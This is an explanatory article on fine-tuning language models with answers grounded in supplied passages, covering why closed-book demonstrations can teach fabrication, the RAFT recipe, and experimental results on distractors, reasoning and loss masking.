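# Fine-tuning language models on answers grounded in supplied documents

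## Why expert answers in training data can teach a model to fabricate

A large language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. In pretraining, the first stage of its development, the network processes an enormous body of text and adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine its output, until its predictions come close to the actual text. It learns grammar and many facts this way. Parametric knowledge is whatever a model can state from its weights alone.

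A pretrained model continues text, so when given a question it may answer it, list further questions, or remark on how important the question is (Goldberg, 2023, *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*). Developers usually correct this with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). They collect example prompts, pair each with the response they want, and continue training on these pairs, called demonstrations, with the same next-token objective as in pretraining. Often a person who knows the subject writes the response, but sometimes a stronger model does.

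If the prompt contains only a question, the model has to answer closed-book. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search system instead finds passages relevant to the question, and software adds them to the prompt before the model answers. Ted Sanders of OpenAI, quoted in Willison (2023), compared this to taking an exam with open notes, and recommended against using fine-tuning to teach a model facts.

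Fine-tuning on grounded answers combines the two techniques. Each demonstration's prompt contains supporting passages that together cover every factual claim in the response, so a reader could derive the response from them. This trains the model to draw an expert answer from documents instead of producing it from memory. Grounded demonstrations take more work to prepare than plain questions and answers, but the reason for using them is a suspicion that the plain ones teach models to fabricate. Fabrication, more commonly called hallucination, here means making a factual statement that neither the supplied passages nor accurate parametric knowledge supports.

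### Imitating an answer the model does not know

The best-known version of the argument comes from a 2023 talk at Berkeley by John Schulman, a cofounder of OpenAI who, according to UC Berkeley's announcement, was then leading a team on ChatGPT and reinforcement learning from human feedback. In his example, as reported by The Decoder, the fine-tuning data contain a question asking for the name of the Han Solo spin-off film, with the correct answer, *Solo*. If the model learned that fact in pretraining, the demonstration teaches it to retrieve what it has learned, but if it didn't, the demonstration teaches it to name a film without having learned which one is right. The annotator has done nothing wrong in either case and cannot tell which case applies.

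Goldberg wrote up the argument in April 2023 and took the second case a step further. Training a model on an answer it doesn't know can have one of two effects. The model may memorise that particular question and answer, which Goldberg considered harmless but of little use, since SFT is meant to affect questions outside the training set. Or the model may generalise by learning to supply a plausible film title whenever it is asked for one, in which case better generalisation leads to more fabrication.

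The expert can also be another model. Goldberg applied the same reasoning to the practice of training public base models on the outputs of OpenAI's GPT models. The base model and the GPT model have learned different facts, so the base model learns to fabricate when an answer requires facts that only the GPT model has learned. It may also learn to decline questions that it could answer but the GPT model could not.

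The argument does not cover everything people ask of a model, and Goldberg was careful about this. He distinguished three kinds of request:

- Text-grounded requests supply a text and ask for something the text determines: a summary, a translation, the population figure it mentions.
- Knowledge-seeking requests, such as a question about the common causes of flu, supply no text and call for a true answer from the model's own knowledge.
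- Creative requests ask for a story or the like, where truth is beside the point.

Expert answers cause this problem only for knowledge-seeking requests, where the annotator draws on facts the model may lack and nobody can inspect the weights to find out. For a text-grounded request, the annotator and the model have the same facts. The model could in principle work out a correct response from its prompt, so training it to imitate such a response rewards doing so.

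Suppose a clinic's protocol caps a drug at 20 mg a day for patients with kidney disease, but a language model learned in pretraining that the cap is 40 mg. A pharmacist writes a demonstration whose prompt asks for the maximum dose in kidney disease and whose response is "20 mg a day". Without the protocol in the prompt, this is a closed-book, knowledge-seeking request, and the response contradicts the only information the model has. Adding the protocol page to the prompt turns the same question and response into a text-grounded task.

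Goldberg concluded that knowledge-seeking requests require reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and receives a score for each. Made-up answers are mostly wrong and score badly, so training should discourage them. He said the argument "provably holds", which is too strong, because how a network generalises from unknown answers is an empirical matter. Readers raised objections in the comments on his post. One argued that the reasoning applies only to small-scale fine-tuning of the last few layers, and that updating all the weights amounts to more pretraining, in which the model simply learns the new fact. That objection needed to be tested by experiment. Another reader pointed to a figure in OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, in which models after SFT hallucinated less than both the base models and the models after reinforcement learning. However, that figure measured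 hallucination on closed-domain tasks such as summarising a supplied text, to which Goldberg's argument does not apply.

### Testing known against unknown facts

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned all the weights of PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google base model, on short factual questions. The questions came from EntityQuestions, a dataset that turns Wikidata entries into questions such as "Where is Paris located?". Each training set had 6,142 examples covering 12 relations, such as place of birth, spouse and record label. The researchers varied the share of examples whose answers the model did not already know.

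The researchers judged whether the base model knew a fact by counting its correct answers. They asked it each question using ten different prompts, each beginning with four randomly chosen solved examples of the same type. For each prompt, they recorded the greedy answer, made by taking the most probable token at each step, and 16 answers sampled from the model's probabilities at temperature 0.5, which favours likelier tokens. This produced 170 answers per question and more than 15 million for the dataset. They used the results to sort each fact into one of four categories.

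| Category | Answers from the base model | Share of dataset | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | Greedy answer always correct | 24% | Who founded Science of Mind? (Ernest Holmes) |
| MaybeKnown | Greedy answer correct under some prompts | 23% | What is the capital of Toledo District? (Punta Gorda) |
| WeaklyKnown | Greedy answer never correct, a random draw sometimes | 17% | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? (Journalist) |
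| Unknown | Never correct | 36% | Where is Benedict located? (Hubbard County) |

The Unknown label seems accurate, since no fine-tuned model in the comparison of categories got more than 3.2% of the Unknown test questions right. Training and test questions shared no subjects or answers, so a model could not learn a test answer during fine-tuning. Any difference in test accuracy between two fine-tuned models therefore comes mostly from questions that the base model could answer. Gekhman and colleagues likewise define hallucination in their study as a wrong answer, after fine-tuning, to a question the model could answer before.

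The model fitted Unknown examples much more slowly than the rest. Accuracy on a separate development set peaked after five to ten epochs (passes through the training data), when the model reproduced most of the known answers but only a few of the unknown ones. If training stopped there, the Unknown examples did almost no harm, and removing them from the training set barely changed test accuracy. After 50 epochs the model reproduced every training answer, but its test accuracy had dropped, and the drop was larger when more of the training examples were Unknown. When all of them were Unknown, accuracy on HighlyKnown test questions, which the base model had got right under all ten prompts, fell from 95.6% at the early stopping point to 55.8% at the end of training.

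A linear regression over all the training sets and epochs summarises the pattern:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × (fitted known share) − 8.3 × (fitted unknown share)

Accuracy is in per cent, and the two shares are fractions of the whole training set that count only the examples the model has come to answer correctly. If half the training set is known and half unknown, and training stops when the model has fitted all of the known half and none of the unknown half, predicted accuracy is 36.9 + 7.3 × 0.5, or 40.55%. If training continues until the model has fitted everything, the last term subtracts 8.3 × 0.5 = 4.15 points, which leaves 36.4%. Gekhman and colleagues measured 43.0% at early stopping for this mixture and 38.8% after 50 epochs. The regression's predictions are therefore about 2.4 points too low in both cases, but its predicted drop is close to the measured 4.2 points. The two coefficients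 are nearly the same size, so fitting one unknown example lowers accuracy by about as much as fitting one known example raises it.

A regression like this shows only correlations during training. The deletion experiment is better evidence about causes. Without the Unknown examples, 50 epochs of training lowered accuracy only slightly, so long training alone cannot explain the drop. Accuracy also fell on kinds of questions absent from the training data. Learning unknown facts about the locations of places lowered accuracy on questions about who founded what, by up to 6 points, compared with up to 14 for the relations in the training set.

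This answers the objection about updating all the weights. The experiment fits Schulman's argument less well than people often assume, because Schulman was worried about questions a model cannot answer, and the experiment measured damage on questions it could. The damage appeared when the model memorised unknown pairs, which Goldberg had thought harmless. Gekhman and colleagues took the spread to unrelated questions as a sign that the model had learned a general behaviour of answering without grounds. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) reproduced the drop on newer models but attributed it mainly to interference between similar facts. Both explanations suggest that people preparing training data should avoid making the model learn unknown facts from SFT responses.

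The experiment used one model and answers a few words long, which limits how far the result generalizes. Every question was also closed-book, so the experiment provides evidence about the problem but does not test whether training on answers grounded in supplied documents would fix it.

Later support comes from a small, fully controlled experiment. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 44 million parameters, excluding embeddings, on synthetic biographies of made-up people, each with six attributes such as birthplace and employer. The model first learned how common each attribute value was, then stopped improving for a while, then began to associate individual people with their attributes. At that point it also began giving confident but wrong details about people it had never encountered. Fabrication can evidently start without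 any SFT, so Schulman's argument can account for only part of it.

When Zucchet and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on new people, its performance on the old ones collapsed within a few hundred training steps, before it had learned much about the new ones. Mixing old biographies back into the data helped restore what the model had lost but did not prevent the initial collapse. Fine-tuning on people the model already knew caused no such collapse. The timing is hard to reconcile with the PaLM 2-S results, where the harmless early phase lasted roughly 240 to 480 steps (five to ten epochs at a batch size of 128). A very small model trained on artificial data may be more prone to this collapse.

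Early stopping looks less dependable when the answers are longer. In *Navigating the Helpfulness-Truthfulness Trade-Off with Uncertainty-Aware Instruction Fine-Tuning*, Wu, Ni and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B for only three epochs on LFRQA, a collection of long human-written answers full of niche facts a writer would need to look up. They then had the model write biographies and checked the individual claims. The share of true claims fell from 56.5% when the model was trained on a tenth of the collection to 50.2% when it was trained on all of it. On a second benchmark, which asks about a wider range of entities, the share fell from 82.2% to 73.8%. More data alone should not cause this drop, and when Wu and colleagues removed the unfamiliar claims from the answers, truthfulness rose as they added data.

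### Truthful answers or familiar ones

Anyone who assembles closed-book demonstrations for a specialist model therefore has to weigh usefulness against the risk of teaching the model to fabricate. An expert's full answer is true and useful but may contain facts the model lacks. Limiting the answer to facts the model already has avoids that risk but leaves out much of what the expert could contribute.

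In *FLAME*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) tried to train Llama-2 7B to write more accurate biographies and found that training on more accurate answers could make it less accurate. With retrieved passages in its prompt, the pretrained model scored 55.4 on FActScore, the percentage of individual claims in a text that a checker can confirm. Without passages it scored 39.1. They then used the better biographies as training responses and left the passages out of the prompts. The resulting model scored 35.7, compared with 37.9 for a model trained on biographies written without retrieval. This gap of about two points, measured over 183 people on a model that is now old, would not prove much on its own, but it became very large in preference training, which teaches a model to favour one response over another. With the retrieval-based biographies as the favoured responses and the model's own as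 the rejected ones, the score fell to 23.5.

Better training answers made a worse model, plausibly because the answers were improved by retrieved facts that the model lacked when it had to reproduce them. Wu and colleagues give a small example of the same problem in ordinary training data. A response in LIMA, a well-regarded set of demonstrations, cites a specific 2009 paper to support a claim about how glial cells migrate in the brain. From this response, a model that has never seen the paper can learn only to attach a name and a year to claims about glial cells.

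In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) broke the responses in OpenAssistant, a general-purpose dataset written by volunteers, into individual claims. They then tested whether Qwen3-4B, a small recent model, could recall each claim when asked in several ways. It could recall 79.4% of the claims that required knowledge, so training on these responses would teach it to assert the remaining fifth or so without knowing them. That fraction would presumably be a good deal higher for answers written by pharmacists about their own clinic's rules.

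Becker and colleagues also measured the drawbacks of trimming. They built three versions of the training data with the same prompts and the same number of refusals, in which the claims requiring knowledge were all known, half known or all unknown to the model. Moving from half known to all known raised the share of true claims in biographies from 39.5% to 51.8%. But the number of true claims fell from 4,268 to 2,679, and refusals rose from 13 to 214 out of 500 requests. Some of that loss is welcome, because in the paper's main comparison the model with trimmed training data refused almost exclusively about people on whom the ordinary model had made things up. But it also refused some questions about well-known subjects. Oddly, the versions with half and with none of the claims known produced almost equal shares of true claims (39.5% and 39.1%), so on this model a partial clean-up would have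 helped very little.

Wu and colleagues found the same trade-off when they measured helpfulness. Removing unfamiliar claims from the training answers made the model more truthful, but a judge told to disregard truth rated its answers as less helpful. The trade-off is about as bad as it can be for the invented clinic, because trimming the pharmacist's response to what the model knows would remove the 20 mg cap, which was the whole answer.

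### Putting the source in the prompt

Both ways of losing assume that the response has to come out of the weights. Grounded demonstrations drop that assumption. SFT adjusts the model so as to raise the probability of the demonstrated response given the prompt. For a closed-book demonstration that quantity is

P(answer | question)

and for a grounded one it is

P(answer | question, passages).

The training loss is the negative logarithm of whichever applies. Leo Gao (2021), in *behavior cloning is miscalibrated*, had already explained, two years before Schulman's talk, why the first of these goes wrong when the demonstrator has seen something that the model has not. Applied to documents, his point is that the two probabilities are connected:

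P(answer | question) = Σ P(answer | question, passages) × P(passages | question)

where the sum runs over all the passages that might exist. The expert has read the actual passage and writes accordingly. A model without it can match the expert's behaviour only by drawing a possible passage from its own expectations and then answering as though it had read that one. It copies the expert's certainty along with the expert's wording, because the expert really was certain.

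Suppose that before fine-tuning, without the invented clinic's protocol in the prompt, the model gives 40 mg a probability of 0.7, 20 mg a probability of 0.1, and other doses the remaining 0.2. The closed-book demonstration with the response "20 mg a day" then has a loss of −ln 0.1, about 2.3, and training pushes hard to lower it. It can do so by storing this one clinic's rule, which is the kind of learning that went badly in the experiments above, or by shifting the model towards low doses or clinic-specific figures in general. Neither helps when someone asks about a different clinic. With the protocol page in the prompt, a model with ordinary reading ability might already give 20 mg a probability of 0.95, for a loss of about 0.05. The model then has little left to learn, and what it learns is the better habit of finding the line about kidney disease and reporting the figure.

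Becker and colleagues count a claim in a response as required knowledge only if it is "not already provided" in the prompt. By this definition, the model must supply the 20 mg cap in the clinic's closed-book demonstration but not in the grounded version. The expert can then be as specific as the document allows without requiring facts the model doesn't know. Supplying the source is meant to resolve the dilemma in this way, and recipes such as RAFT (retrieval-augmented fine-tuning) do so by putting passages in the training prompts. Goldberg observed in 2023 that supervised training works very well on text-grounded tasks, though he offered no measurements.

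A high P(answer | question, passages) shows that the response is likely given the passages, but not that the model got it from them. If the model had also memorized 20 mg, the loss would have been low with or without the protocol, and training would have done little to teach it to use the protocol. The model also needs some knowledge of its own to use a passage. If the protocol uses "renal impairment" and the question uses "kidney disease", the model must know that the two terms are related.

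Gao considered supplying all the missing information in the context but thought this impractical, because people leave so much of what they know implicit when they write. He was most bothered that nothing signals when information is missing. For example, the pharmacist might, out of long habit, add to the invented response that the patient needs a blood test after two weeks, even though the protocol page does not mention one. That sentence is a closed-book demonstration inside a grounded one. Training will run normally, and the sentence will further train the model to state things it has no source for.

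## Building training examples from documents

Starting from the documents and writing the question and response afterwards is one way to keep sentences like the pharmacist's remark about a blood test out of the training data. Most recipes for grounded demonstrations work in this order. Later work usually builds on retrieval-augmented fine-tuning, which Zhang, Patil and colleagues introduced in *RAFT* (2024). By September of that year, Vidal's *The Future of AI* (2024) gave Microsoft Azure users a recipe for generating RAFT data with Llama 3.1 405B, and others have since applied the method to financial rulebooks, reactor handbooks and equipment manuals.

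### From a document to a question

The first step is to split the documents into chunks short enough for several to fit in one prompt. A RAFT data generator on PyPI, the public index of Python packages, makes 512-token chunks by default. *AccurateRAG* (Nguyen, Tran and colleagues, 2025) varies the length so that each chunk holds one complete unit, such as a short subsection, and adds a little of the neighbouring text at each end. In the invented clinic protocol, a badly placed split could leave the heading "Renal impairment" at the end of one chunk and "maximum 20 mg a day" at the start of the next. A question written from the second chunk would then wrongly apply the limit to all patients, not just those with renal impairment.

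The best way to split documents into chunks may depend on the model. In *Multimodal Language Models Benchmarked Against the NRC Reactor Operator Licensing Examination*, Hwang, Lee and Alam (2026) tested Gemma 4 31B, an open-weight Google model, on 697 questions from US reactor operator exams, with passages from engineering handbooks in the prompt. Before fine-tuning, the model scored 64.6% with chunks that followed the handbooks' headings and 62.3% with fixed chunks of 1,000 characters. After closed-book SFT, it did better with the fixed chunks (79.8% against 77.6%). The gaps are small, but they are a reason to compare splitting methods on the fine-tuned model as well as the base model.

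Tables often cause trouble. If software flattens a dose table into a string of words, the text no longer shows which number belongs to which group of patients. Nguyen and colleagues convert tables to Markdown, a plain-text format that keeps rows and columns. On FinanceBench, a set of 150 questions about company reports, replacing their converter with an off-the-shelf tool lowered accuracy from 38.7% to 34.7%, a difference of six questions.

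Sobhan and Haque (2025), in *LLM-Assisted Question-Answering on Technical Documents Using Structured Data-Aware Retrieval Augmented Generation*, had a language model rewrite each table as sentences, which can introduce errors. In their sample output, the model explains a column headed k in a table of cable insulation types as thermal conductivity. It is almost certainly the dielectric constant, since the next column gives dielectric loss and the values match textbook dielectric constants (2.3 for cross-linked polyethylene, for instance). The sentences then join the document collection as if they were part of the manual, so a response that quotes them is grounded in the supplied text but repeats the model's error.

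A language model usually writes the question next, with the chunk in its prompt. The PyPI tool generates five questions per chunk by default, while Sobhan and Haque used one for each of 1,040 chunks. Nguyen and colleagues ask for both simple questions, which one sentence can answer, and complex ones, which need several sentences. They then have the model answer every question from the chunk and discard those it can't answer.

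Writing a question from a chunk also settles which passage supports the answer, because it is that chunk. The code in *Distractor document chunk size*, a GitHub discussion that cemremengu opened, puts the source chunk into the list of passages and adds other chunks at random. A team that already has questions, from patients or from an exam, has to search for a passage to support each answer, and the search can fail. But questions written from a chunk tend to repeat its wording. Nurses at the invented clinic will ask about kidney disease even if the protocol only uses "renal impairment", so some of the questions are worth rewriting in the nurses' words.

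### An answer that quotes its source

Zhang and colleagues took questions and correct answers from existing datasets and used GPT-4 to write most of the responses. They gave it the question, the passages and the correct answer, and asked for the reasoning that leads from the passages to the answer. Writing out intermediate steps like this is called chain of thought. Each response has parts labelled Reason and Answer. In the reason, any text copied from a passage appears between the markers "begin quote" and "end quote", each enclosed in double hash signs. Zhao, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Study of Retrieval Augmented Generation with Chain-of-Thought*, repeated the experiment using GPT-3.5 to write the responses, and added to the instructions that text outside the markers is not a direct copy.

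The table sets the example that Zhang and colleagues published beside an invented one for the clinic.

| Part | Oberoi hotel example | Invented clinic example |
|---|---|---|
| Question | In which city does the Oberoi family's hotel company have its head office? | What is the maximum dose of the drug in kidney disease? |
| Supporting passages | One on the family's role in The Oberoi Group, one on the group's head office | The protocol page with the line "In renal impairment, do not exceed 20 mg a day." |
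| Distractor | A Ritz-Carlton hotel in Jakarta | A page on storing vaccines |
| Reason | Quotes the line that ties the family to the group, then: BEGIN QUOTE The Oberoi Group … head office in Delhi. END QUOTE | BEGIN QUOTE In renal impairment, do not exceed 20 mg a day. END QUOTE Renal impairment means that the kidneys work poorly, so this limit covers kidney disease. |
| Answer | Delhi | 20 mg a day |

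Answering the Oberoi question requires combining the line about the family in one passage with the line about the company in the other. The clinic example needs only one line, but the reason must still link the protocol's term to the one in the question. The markers also let a program check whether the quoted words appear in the passage and reject the example if they don't, although a genuine quote may still fail to support the answer.

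### The prompt and the loss

A real search returns some useless passages along with the useful ones, so RAFT adds distractors to the training prompts. The formula for the whole dataset is

P of the examples: Q + D* + D₁ + D₂ + … + Dₖ → A*

1 − P of the examples: Q + D₁ + D₂ + … + Dₖ → A*

Q is the question, D* is the supporting passage or passages, D₁ to Dₖ are the distractors, and A* is the response with its reasoning. The arrow separates the prompt from the response. P is the share of examples that keep the supporting passage.

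If the supporting passage always came first, the model could learn to answer from whatever comes first. Nguyen and colleagues therefore shuffle the passages. *Automated Regulatory Compliance Question Answering in Financial Services with Domain-Adapted Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Deußer, Pillai and colleagues, 2026), which adapts RAFT to financial rulebooks, also shuffles them. Its prompts contain four passages whether or not the supporting one is among them, so the model can't use the number of passages to tell whether it is present.

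During training the software feeds in the whole example, but only the response should count towards the loss. Hwang and colleagues describe the usual way to arrange this: every token of the prompt gets the label −100, which the loss function skips. The loss for one example is then

−Σ ln P(yₜ | question, passages, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

where y₁, y₂ and so on are the tokens of the response. Without this mask the model would also learn to predict the passages, which amounts to further pretraining on the documents, distractors included. With five passages of 512 tokens and a response of 100 tokens, the passages would make up 96% of the tokens that count.

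Something like this may have happened to Sobhan and Haque. Their validation loss fell only from 2.48 to 2.43 over three epochs. A loss of 2.43 corresponds to a typical probability of about 9% per token, which is very low for responses that mostly restate text from the prompt.

Quoting the source also changes which tokens are hard to predict. In the invented clinic response, the quoted line comes before the final answer, so the "20" in that answer is nearly certain. The hard prediction is at the start of the quote, where the model has to pick one line out of several passages. A response of only "20 mg a day" doesn't include that step.

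### RAFT against closed-book fine-tuning

Zhang and colleagues tested the recipe on LLaMA-2-7B, a small Meta model from 2023. PubMedQA contains yes-or-no questions about biomedical research, and HotpotQA contains questions that require combining facts from several Wikipedia articles. In the other three datasets, the task is to give the right code to load a machine-learning model from HuggingFace, Torch Hub or TensorFlow Hub. They mainly compared the recipe with closed-book fine-tuning on the same domain, tested both without passages and with retrieved passages in the prompt. All scores are percentages.

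| Model | PubMedQA | HotpotQA | HuggingFace | Torch Hub | TensorFlow Hub |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 with retrieval | 71.60 | 41.5 | 29.08 | 60.21 | 65.59 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 56.5 | 0.54 | 0.22 | 0 | 0 |
| LLaMA-2-7B with retrieval | 58.8 | 0.03 | 26.43 | 8.60 | 43.06 |
| Closed-book fine-tuning | 59.7 | 6.38 | 61.06 | 84.94 | 86.56 |
| Closed-book fine-tuning, tested with retrieval | 71.6 | 4.41 | 42.59 | 82.80 | 60.29 |
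| RAFT | 73.30 | 35.28 | 74.00 | 84.95 | 86.86 |
| RAFT without reasoning | 68.30 | 25.62 | 59.07 | 86.56 | 83.21 |

The gains over the untuned model reach 76 points with retrieval, but they are weak evidence of better reading. Zhang and colleagues attribute the untuned model's near-zero scores to answers in the wrong style, which any fine-tuning on the dataset would correct.

When retrieved passages were added to its prompt, the closed-book model's score fell by 18 points on HuggingFace and 26 on TensorFlow Hub. Fine-tuning had taught it to produce the right kind of answer from memory, and the passages seem to have interfered. This is the strongest evidence in the table for including passages in the training prompts if the model will be given them in use.

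RAFT's advantage looks smaller, though, when compared with the better of the two closed-book results for each dataset. RAFT leads by 28.9 points on HotpotQA and 12.9 on HuggingFace, but only 1.7 on PubMedQA and 0.3 on TensorFlow Hub. On Torch Hub, RAFT scored 84.95 and the better closed-book model 84.94. Every Torch Hub score in the table matches a whole number of correct answers out of 186, and 158 out of 186 is 84.946%, so the two models almost certainly got the same number right. On HotpotQA, where RAFT's lead is largest, GPT-3.5 with retrieval still did better without fine-tuning on the dataset, though it is a much larger model.

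### What the reasoning contributes

RAFT changes the response as well as the prompt, so its gains may not come entirely from the passages. When Zhang and colleagues kept the passages but trained on bare answers, without reasoning, RAFT scored below the better closed-book result on PubMedQA, HuggingFace and TensorFlow Hub. Adding reasoning to the responses raised the score by 14.9 points on HuggingFace and 9.7 on HotpotQA, but lowered it by 1.6 on Torch Hub. Their explanation for the lower scores without reasoning is that the loss on a bare answer falls very quickly and the model starts to overfit.

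Zhao and colleagues found something similar with the same LLaMA-2 model. They kept the supporting passage in every example, along with four distractors. On HotpotQA, closed-book fine-tuning followed by retrieval scored 27.40, far above the 4.41 in the original paper, which suggests that the original comparison overstated RAFT's advantage. Training with passages but without reasoning scored only slightly higher, at 28.74, and adding the reasoning raised the score to 39.48. On PubMedQA, training with passages and answers without reasoning scored only 54.80, compared with 71.71 for the closed-book model with retrieval and 74.36 for full RAFT.

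Training with passages helped when Zhao and colleagues removed the distractors from the HotpotQA test prompts. Closed-book fine-tuning scored 45.26, training with passages and bare answers scored 52.38, and full RAFT scored 54.20, so most of the gain in this test came from the passages. The reasoning seems to help mainly when the model has to find the right passage among wrong ones, which would make sense if writing out a quote forces the model to choose one. The closed-book model was trained on bare answers, so it differs from full RAFT in both passages and reasoning, and comparing the two does not isolate the effect of either.

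Nguyen and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B on RAFT's five datasets without written reasoning. They kept the original passage in every training example and drew the other passages from search results. Their model scored higher than full RAFT on four of the five datasets, including HotpotQA (45.71 against 35.28), but lower on HuggingFace (68.36 against 74.00). They also fine-tuned the search system, which could account for much of the improvement because better search puts the supporting passage into more of the test prompts.

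### Distractors, and examples without their source

Zhang and colleagues varied the number of distractors on three sets of general-knowledge questions: HotpotQA, Natural Questions and TriviaQA. They gave every model the top three retrieved passages at test time. Training with the supporting passage alone often gave worse results than training with distractors. The best number of distractors was three for Natural Questions, two for TriviaQA and one for HotpotQA, all fewer than the four used in their main experiments. Models trained with distractors were also more robust to changes in the number of passages at test time. The kind of distractor matters too. A page with the dose for healthy adults would be harder to ignore than the clinic's page on vaccine storage.

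Zhang and colleagues also varied P, the share of examples that keep the supporting passage. The best value ranged from 40% to 100% depending on the dataset, although one would expect 100% to be best for a model that has to learn to read. They recommend leaving the passage out of some examples and give 80% as a value that seemed to help. They explain that leaving it out means "compelling the model to memorize answers instead of deriving them" from the context.

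That is a strange goal for a method of answering from documents. In the remaining 1 − P examples, the prompt holds a question and some irrelevant passages, but the response is still the expert's answer. These are the ungrounded demonstrations that Schulman warns about. They may even be worse than ordinary closed-book ones, because the formula has the same A* on both lines, and A* contains quotations from the supporting passage. Taken literally, this would train the model to make up quotations. In the invented clinic example without its protocol page, the model would put quote markers around "In renal impairment, do not exceed 20 mg a day" when the prompt contains only a page about vaccines.

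These examples can also carry a lot of weight in training. Earlier, the clinic's model had a loss of about 0.05 on "20 mg a day" with the protocol in the prompt and 2.30 without it. Suppose that irrelevant passages leave the second figure unchanged. If P is 0.8, the average loss on the answer at the start of training is

0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 2.30 = 0.04 + 0.46 = 0.50

In these invented figures, a fifth of the examples produce over nine tenths of the loss, and better reading does not reduce that part of the loss. The imbalance will appear whenever a model reads well but does not know the facts, which is when grounded demonstrations are supposed to help.

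Memorising could help with RAFT, which is for a fixed collection of documents, because a model that remembers some of the collection could still answer when the search misses the right page. But this cannot explain the results for P, because every test prompt in that experiment included the supporting passage. It remains unclear why a lower P helped on some datasets. For the clinic, memorising would be a liability anyway, since the protocol may change next year.

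Later users of RAFT have mostly stopped leaving the supporting passage out of some examples. Zhao and colleagues and Nguyen and colleagues kept it in every example, as does the PyPI tool by default, with P set to 1.0. Deußer and colleagues leave it out of 30% of their examples, but the responses in those examples state that the documents do not settle the question. They describe RAFT itself as teaching a model to hold back when the evidence is absent, which is a sensible design but not what the original formula does.

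Memorization also makes RAFT's headline scores harder to interpret. Zhang and colleagues openly tested on the same document collection they trained on, because they were interested in a fixed collection. On Torch Hub and TensorFlow Hub, closed-book fine-tuning matched or nearly matched RAFT without any passages, so those scores can't show that RAFT learned to use supplied passages. HotpotQA provides better evidence, because the closed-book model scored only 6.38 there and memory alone is unlikely to explain RAFT's 35.28.

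### Later results on new documents and newer models

Deußer and colleagues divided the 40 rulebook documents of Abu Dhabi Global Market, a financial centre, into separate groups for training and evaluation, because the published split of the question set had let the same documents appear in both. They trained models on only 150 to 200 examples, with responses written by GPT-4o-mini, and scored the answers to 150 questions on an automatic scale from 0 to 1. An answer scores higher if it follows from the passages and covers the obligations in them, and lower if it contains contradictions. After training, the score rose from 0.668 to 0.725 for Qwen2.5-7B, from 0.673 to 0.713 for Teuken-7B and from 0.594 to 0.666 for Gemma-2-2B.

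These gains may not reflect better reading, although they cannot come from remembering the evaluation documents. Untuned Qwen scored 0.657 with no passages in its prompt, only 0.011 lower than with them, so the score barely depends on whether an answer rests on the passages. Qwen also reached 0.725 without training when its prompt included three worked examples. On questions about Australian case law, the adapted Qwen and Gemma did worse than the untuned versions, and only Teuken improved. Deußer and colleagues think the models had largely learned the terse style of rulebook answers. With a fourth model, Gemma-3-12B, the loss hardly changed during training, which they took as a sign that the model could already recover the response from the prompt.

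In *SimCRAFT*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) applied RAFT to planning rather than question answering. They trained Qwen-2.5-7B to plan sequences of software calls for analysing satellite images, with standard procedures as the retrieved passages. Plain RAFT produced a successful plan for 78.6% of test tasks, compared with about 73.6% for fine-tuning without the procedures. Wang and colleagues argue that plain RAFT also teaches a model to copy the retrieved procedure, including its faults. They therefore corrupted some procedures during training and kept the correct plan as the response. The success rate rose to 83.2% with a corruption probability of 0.15 but fell to 76.9% with a probability of 0.5.

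Changing a passage while keeping the same response makes sense when the passage is a template to adapt. It would be a bad idea for a clinic's dosing protocol, where changing the dose to 30 mg and keeping "20 mg a day" as the response would train the model to contradict its source.

In the cleanest comparison, RAFT did worse than closed-book training. Hwang and colleagues trained Gemma 4 31B on 3,577 exam questions, once closed-book and once with retrieved handbook passages in each prompt (RAFT). Both versions learned from the same written reasoning, so only the passages differed. With retrieval at test time and fixed-size chunks, the closed-book version got 79.77% of the questions right and RAFT 77.47%, a gap of 16 questions out of 697. With chunks that followed the headings, the scores were 77.62% and 75.47%. RAFT trailed for both reactor types and both kinds of chunk, but these four comparisons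 reuse the same questions and the same closed-book model, so they are weaker evidence than four independent results would be.

RAFT may have trailed closed-book training partly because the length limit cut off the ends of some responses. Training examples could have at most 2,048 tokens, and the passages could take up most of that space, at up to 7,000 characters. But RAFT trailed by about as much with four fixed chunks of 1,000 characters, which left much more room for the response.

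Hwang and colleagues suspect a flaw in how they built the examples. The model that wrote the reasoning, Gemini 3 Flash, worked from three passages found by one search method, but the training prompts contained up to four passages from a different method. A response could therefore rely on a page missing from the prompt. For example, Gemini might receive a clinic's protocol and confidently answer "20 mg a day", while Gemma is trained on that answer with only a page on vaccines in the prompt. They did not measure how often the two sets of passages overlapped, so this is a guess. Developers can avoid the problem with little extra work by choosing the prompt's passages first and giving whoever writes the response only those passages.

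## Checking that the passages support the whole answer

Choosing the passages before writing the response removes one source of error, but the writer can still add facts that the passages don't contain. Even one unsupported claim is a problem when the rest are supported, because SFT raises the probability of every token in the response, including the tokens in that claim.

A passage can be relevant to a question without supporting the whole answer. Suppose a nurse at the invented clinic asks for the maximum dose in kidney disease and how often to repeat the kidney tests. A search would rightly rank the protocol page first, but the page covers only the dose. If the pharmacist answers both parts, the testing schedule comes from memory, and the example trains the model to fill such gaps itself.

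### Facts that only the writer knew

Hospital records contain many responses of this kind. In *A Data-Centric Approach To Generate Faithful and High Quality Patient Summaries*, Hegselmann, Shen and colleagues (2024) collected summaries that doctors at a Boston hospital wrote for patients going home, and paired each with one section of the patient's record. In 100 summaries, two medical students found 286 statements that the paired section contradicted or did not support. Many of these were probably true, since the doctors had met the patients and could read the rest of the record, but a model that sees only the one section cannot derive them.

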